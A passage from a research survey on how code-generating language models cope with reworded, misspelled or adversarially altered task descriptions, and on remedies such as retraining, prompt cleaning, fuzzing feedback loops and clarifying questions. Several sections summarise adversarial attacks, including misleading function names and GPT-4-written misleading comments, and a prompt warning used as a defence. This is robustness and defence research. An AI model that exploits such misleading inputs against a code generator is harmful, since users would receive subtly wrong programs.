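None of these experiments tested the newest models of 2026 on reworded task descriptions. Liu and colleagues included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, but only when comparing scores on unaltered descriptions. They left closed models out of their uncertainty analysis because it requires token probabilities that the companies don't provide. Their robustness test needs only the finished programs, so the lack of token probabilities wouldn't prevent its use on closed models.

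The experiments also don't cover coding agents, which plan a change, edit files, run tests and revise their work over many steps. Liu and colleagues argue that a small change in the instructions could harm an agent more, because it could affect how the agent uses tools and lead to further errors at each step. This is plausible, but agents could also be less affected, because an agent that runs a program and gets the wrong output has a chance to correct its mistake, while a model with a single attempt does not.

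A direct test would give an agent several versions of the same bug report and run it many times on each. The repeated runs would be essential because an agent makes many more choices than a model that writes one function, so its results can vary more by chance. The unit tests would also have to be free of the unstated requirements that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

### Memorised problems

Most of these experiments treat a model's score on the original wording as its normal ability. But if the model saw the problem during training, it might do unusually well on the published wording, and any rewording would remove this advantage.

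A model that remembers some of a benchmark's answers can seem more sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose it solves 90 of 100 tasks when given the published descriptions, but 70 when a programmer rewords them. The experimenter would conclude from the 22% drop that the model is fragile, even though it might solve 70 tasks in any ordinary wording it had not seen before.

*On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2023) examined eight models, including CodeT5 and CodeGPT, on five datasets from older research. Some of the datasets had the same examples in their training and test sets, which inflated the models' scores. The models also performed poorly when their input changed slightly.

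Only one of the five datasets involved generating code from text, and the others involved repairing, reviewing or translating existing code. Duplicates are also easy to find in a fixed training set, but when a large language model is trained on much of the web, an outsider usually can't check which problems were in its training data, or how often they appeared.

Memorisation would explain the `test_distinct` result well, but this is a single case, and the result would make equal sense if InCoder had assigned nearly equal probabilities to `==` and `!=`. If InCoder had learned the w3resource exercise together with its solution, the clumsy original wording would have helped it recall the answer, and the clearer paraphrase would not.

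ReCode's wider results give little support to the idea that CodeGen depended on memorised sentences. If it had, translating a docstring into German and back should have lowered its score a lot, because this rephrases the whole sentence. On MBPP, it lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score by only 5%. Misspelling words, which keeps the word order, reduced scores far more. However, the translated sentences were often close to the originals, so some might still have matched sentences the model had memorised.

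GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter suggests that newer models may rely more on memory, at least for well-known problems. Gao and colleagues used programming problems collected up to 2025 but still list possible overlap with training data as a limitation.

Experimenters could distinguish memorisation from a real sensitivity to wording by asking several programmers to describe each task independently. If a model does equally well on all the new descriptions but better on the published one, it has probably memorised the published one. If its results vary just as much among the new descriptions, the wording itself matters. Experimenters could also use problems written after the model's training ended, since the model can't have memorised any version of them.

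## Retraining, and checking programs before use

Researchers who find adversarial examples for a classifier often add them to its training data. The evidence that this helps text classifiers is mixed, since Jin and colleagues reported a gain that Morris and colleagues couldn't reproduce. Developers of code generators can retrain their models in much the same way. Unlike developers of classifiers, they can also run a generated program before anyone relies on it, and repair or discard it if it fails.

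### Training on altered prompts

Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*, retrained three models that turn English descriptions into assembly code. They swapped words in the training descriptions for synonyms, or left words out. The altered descriptions replaced the originals, so the training set stayed the same size. Three people judged whether each output correctly implemented its description. The table shows the share of correct outputs on 590 test descriptions, before and after retraining on a fully altered training set.

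| Model | Unaltered test | Synonyms, before | Synonyms, after | Missing words, before | Missing words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 65% | 51% | 57% | 33% | 40% |
| CodeBERT | 69% | 49% | 64% | 32% | 48% |
| CodeT5+ | 69% | 42% | 67% | 37% | 47% |

Retraining CodeT5+ on descriptions with synonyms swapped in brought it almost back to its score on unaltered descriptions. Retraining on descriptions with words missing helped less, probably because removing a word can also remove information. One description in the data was just "Negate it", where "it" meant a register (a small storage location in the processor) named in the previous description. The models wrote a placeholder instead of the register's name.

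Training with half the training set altered lowered scores on unaltered descriptions by at most about 2 percentage points and raised them by as much as 4.6, depending on the model and the kind of change. Improta and colleagues used a single split into training and test data, so differences of this size may not be reliable.

Part of the improvement may come from familiar vocabulary. The same procedure chose the synonyms for training and testing, and it enlarged the training vocabulary from 2,536 to 3,094 words. The retraining data therefore probably included many of the test synonyms.

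Models such as CodeGen need a different training method, because they learn by predicting every token in a file, including the comments. If the file contains misspellings and useless loops, the model learns to write those too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, prevented this by changing the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

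The sum leaves out tokens that come from a misspelling, a synonym or an insertion, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Renamed variables stay in the sum because a program that continues from a renamed variable has to use the new name. AlgoLisp++ did not have this step because it paired altered descriptions with unchanged programs.

Zhang and colleagues also borrowed a technique from image classifiers that penalises the model when its predictions for the original and altered versions differ. A classifier makes one prediction per input, so the comparison is simple. Two versions of a file can differ in length, so they had to match the tokens that both versions share and compare the predictions there.

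They retrained three sizes of CodeGen and tested them on ReCode, with ten altered versions of each prompt for every kind of change. These are the results for the six-billion-parameter model:

| Additional training | Pass rate, original docstring | Robust pass, docstring changes | Robust pass, syntax changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| Unaltered code | 40.1% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
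| Some altered code | 37.6% | 20.5% | 27.7% |
| Full CodeFort method | 37.9% | 23.1% | 27.7% |

The second row is a control, and it shows that extra training on unaltered code accounts for most of the improvement on docstring changes. Adding altered code raised robust pass by only another 0.3 percentage points and lowered the ordinary pass rate by 2.5. The full method did better, raising robust pass by 2.9 points and lowering the ordinary pass rate by 2.2. For the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, the ordinary pass rate did not fall.

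Zhang and colleagues report that robust pass, averaged over the three models and all kinds of change, rose from 14.8% to 21.7%. Nearly two-thirds of this gain came from syntax changes. Most of the syntax losses in ReCode had come from inserted useless code, which follows a few fixed patterns that a model can probably learn to ignore. The average gain for docstring changes was 3.3 points.

Contrastive learning trains a model to form similar internal representations of the original and altered versions of a file. It had made models that analyse code more robust, but it hardly worked here. On the smallest CodeGen model, it raised average robust pass from 7.5% to 7.8%, while adding altered code to the training data raised the figure to 10.6%.

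These gains may not carry over to kinds of change absent from the training data. Improta and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of change, and Zhang and colleagues took both their training and test changes from ReCode. In the AlgoLisp experiment, retraining helped SketchAdapt with reordered clauses but did little for interchanged variables. To measure transfer, an experiment would have to test on at least one kind of change left out of training.

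### Cleaning up the prompt

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change its input. Yang and colleagues paired their attack on function names with a defence that replaces the user's function name. The defence searches a collection of existing functions for the one whose description is most similar to the user's. A small language model then suggests a new name based on both descriptions and the existing function's name. The code generator receives this new name along with the user's description and parameters.

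On HumanEval, this recovered most of the tasks lost to the attack:

| Model | Solved before the attack | Solved after it | Solved with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 31 | 21 | 30 |
| CodeGen | 35 | 20 | 36 |
| CodeT5+ | 36 | 20 | 33 |

Replacing the attacked names also worked better than retraining in an experiment with Java functions. The attack lowered CodeT5's CodeBLEU score from 46.1 to 31.6. Retraining the model with those names hidden raised the score to 37.4, while replacing them restored it to 46.1.

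The defence never uses the original name, so it should work equally well against untested kinds of bad name. But it depends entirely on the description, so a rewording that misleads the code generator could also mislead the model that writes the name. The generator would then receive two misleading cues.

Hossen and Hei (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, tried a simpler defence, a warning in the prompt. They attacked the models by having GPT-4 add one to three lines of misleading code or comments after each task. For comparison, they also used handwritten lines, such as the comment "Two pointers approach!", which recommends a technique whether or not it suits the task. GPT-4's lines lowered first-attempt pass rates by 12% to 34% for open models and 3% to 25% for commercial ones. GPT-4 wrote its lines without access to the other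 models' answers, so a search that used those answers might have lowered pass rates further.

The warning told the model that the problem might contain misleading code or statements and that it should ignore them. Hossen and Hei calculated how much of the loss this recovered:

recovery = (pass rate with warning − pass rate under attack) / (original pass rate − pass rate under attack)

The warning generally helped commercial models more than open ones. Gemini 1.5's score on HumanEval fell from 74.8% to 56.2% and returned to 73.8% with the warning, recovering 95% of the loss. CodeLlama 7B's score on MBPP fell from 51.1% to 38.2%, and the warning lowered it slightly further, to 37.7%.

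Phind-CodeLlama scored 73.7% on the altered HumanEval tasks with the warning, just above its original 73.4%. The original scores come from prompts without the warning, so the recovery figures combine resistance to the misleading lines with any general effect of the longer instructions. Adding the warning to unaltered tasks as well would separate the two and show how much the warning itself lowers scores, if at all.

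Yang and colleagues altered the name, and Hossen and Hei added lines after the task, so neither defence was tested against a reworded description. Hossen and Hei warned the model to rely on the docstring, which doesn't help if the docstring contains the misleading word.

### Testing and repairing the program

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* tests the second kind of remedy on a system that translates programs from C to Rust. The system's input is a finished program and not a description. This makes checking much easier, because the C program supplies the correct output for any input. The system works in a loop:

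1. The model receives the C code and writes a Rust version.
2. A compiler checks whether the Rust code is valid, and a second tool looks for common mistakes. If either finds a problem, the system sends the error messages to the model, which writes a new version.
3. Once the code passes these checks, a fuzzer (a tool that generates large numbers of test inputs) runs the C and Rust programs on the same inputs.
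4. If the programs behave differently on some input, the system reports the difference to the model and asks for a correction.
5. If the fuzzer finds no difference before its time runs out, the system accepts the translation. If the fifth version still fails, the system gives up.

The researchers used 50 C files, mostly from car software. With GPT-4o mini, pass@5 was 0.69 without feedback and 0.78 after one round. Three more rounds raised it only to 0.79. The first round also brought most of the benefit for two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini.

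They then altered the C code or its comments in 51 ways. Most changes had little effect on GPT-4o mini. In random samples of 20 changes, average pass@5 was about 0.01 lower than for unaltered code when the system had no feedback, and practically the same when it had feedback and could use up to five versions. Feedback may therefore make the system more robust, but the loss without it was already very small. The fuzzer's results also guided the repairs and determined which translations counted as correct, so a mistake that the fuzzer consistently missed would not lower the scores.

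Altering the input even raised pass@5 by up to 9% when the researchers combined runs on differently altered versions of each file and counted the best result. Robust pass counts the worst result, but a user with reliable tests needs only one correct program, so trying several wordings helps.

The quality of the tests determines how much a user gains. Suppose a rewording lowers a model's chance of success from 90% to 20%. With ten independent attempts and perfect tests, the chance of finding a correct program is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now suppose the tests accept every correct program but also half of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first program that passes. If p is the model's chance of success, the chance that the accepted program is correct is

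p / (p + (1 − p)/2)

This gives 95% for the original wording and 33% for the rewording. Generating more programs doesn't raise the 33%, because wrong programs keep passing the tests.

Even three good examples can catch a serious mistake. For instance, a tool that ran the assert statements in the `test_distinct` prompt would have rejected InCoder's wrong program.

### When the model writes its own tests

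A benchmark comes with tests, but a programmer who types a single sentence usually has none. A tool can have the model write tests, but the model would write them from the same sentence it may have misread.

Take ReCode's garbled request for "all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". A model could read this as a request for words of exactly four letters and write the following program and test:

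```python
def find_words(text):
    return [w for w in text.split() if len(w) == 4]

assert find_words("I like short words") == ["like"]
```

The program passes, but the original task requires `["like", "short", "words"]`. More tests based on the same misreading would pass too.

These tests can still catch small mistakes. Suppose the model interprets the task correctly but writes `> 4` instead of `>= 4`. Its test would expect all three words, but the program would leave out "like", so the tool would detect the error.

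If the model misreads the request only when writing the test, using that test can make the result worse. Suppose the model writes ten programs, seven of them correct, but its test expects only words of exactly four letters. The test rejects the seven correct programs and accepts any that make the same mistake. A repair loop would have the model revise a correct program until it was wrong.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, tested three systems that divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own role. In the typical design, a planner outlines a solution, a coder writes the program, and a tester writes tests and returns failures to the coder. Lyu and colleagues took tasks that the systems had solved and had GPT-4o rephrase a sentence, add one, split one into two or merge two into one. In a manual check of 500 reworded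 tasks, 99.2% kept their meaning.

Unlike most studies of reworded descriptions, this one used an adversarial search. To replace the missing confidence score, Lyu and colleagues ran each system ten times on every rewording and calculated

reward = drop in pass rate + (1 − average similarity of the plans)

If a rewording reduces the number of correct programs from ten to seven, the first part of the reward is 0.3. A change in the plan adds to the reward even if every program still passes. The search keeps promising rewordings and alters them again. It records a failure only when all ten runs fail. A system with a 50% chance of success would fail ten times in a row on about one rewording in a thousand, so few of the recorded failures are likely to be bad luck on tasks that a system normally solves.

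The search broke between 7.9% and 83.3% of the solved tasks, depending on the system, language model and dataset. PairCoder, for example, wrote a correct program for "return the n-th Fibonacci number" but mishandled an edge case when asked to "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence". Systems built around planning and checking can therefore still be very sensitive to wording. These worst-case figures don't measure whether a tester reduces the losses, which would require running the same system with and without one.

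Lyu and colleagues attribute 75.3% of the failures to the handover between planner and coder. The plans were often sound but left out details, and the coder then misinterpreted them. To address this, the researchers gave the systems several wordings of each task and added an agent that explains the plan to the coder and checks the program against it. These changes solved between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures. However, because the agent checks the program against the plan, it could miss cases where the plan itself misreads the task.

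### Asking the user

If a description leaves out a requirement, the model can only guess at it, however many programs and tests it generates. The user can supply the requirement if the tool prompts for it. For the HumanEval task of sorting numbers by their digit sums, one question about how a minus sign affects the sum would resolve the ambiguity.

A tool could find such questions by running several candidate programs on the same inputs. On the list [1, 11, −12], the three reasonable treatments of the minus sign give three different orders. The tool could show the user these results and ask which one is right. The answer would rule out some of the programs and provide a test that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the request. But if every candidate misinterprets the request in the same way, the results would agree and the tool wouldn't ask.

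The GPT-4o experiment in *Planning-Driven Programming* gives this idea limited support. An explanation of the rule was enough for the digit-sum task, but the researchers gave it without being asked, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would have asked the right question. The nested-brackets task stayed unclear even after a rewrite, which suggests that some requirements are hard to settle with a short answer.

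Questions also take up the user's time, and a tool that asked one after every harmless paraphrase would be a nuisance. A fair experiment would count unnecessary questions as well as additional tasks solved. It would also need a person or program to answer the questions without giving away the solution, and the usual benchmarks don't provide one.
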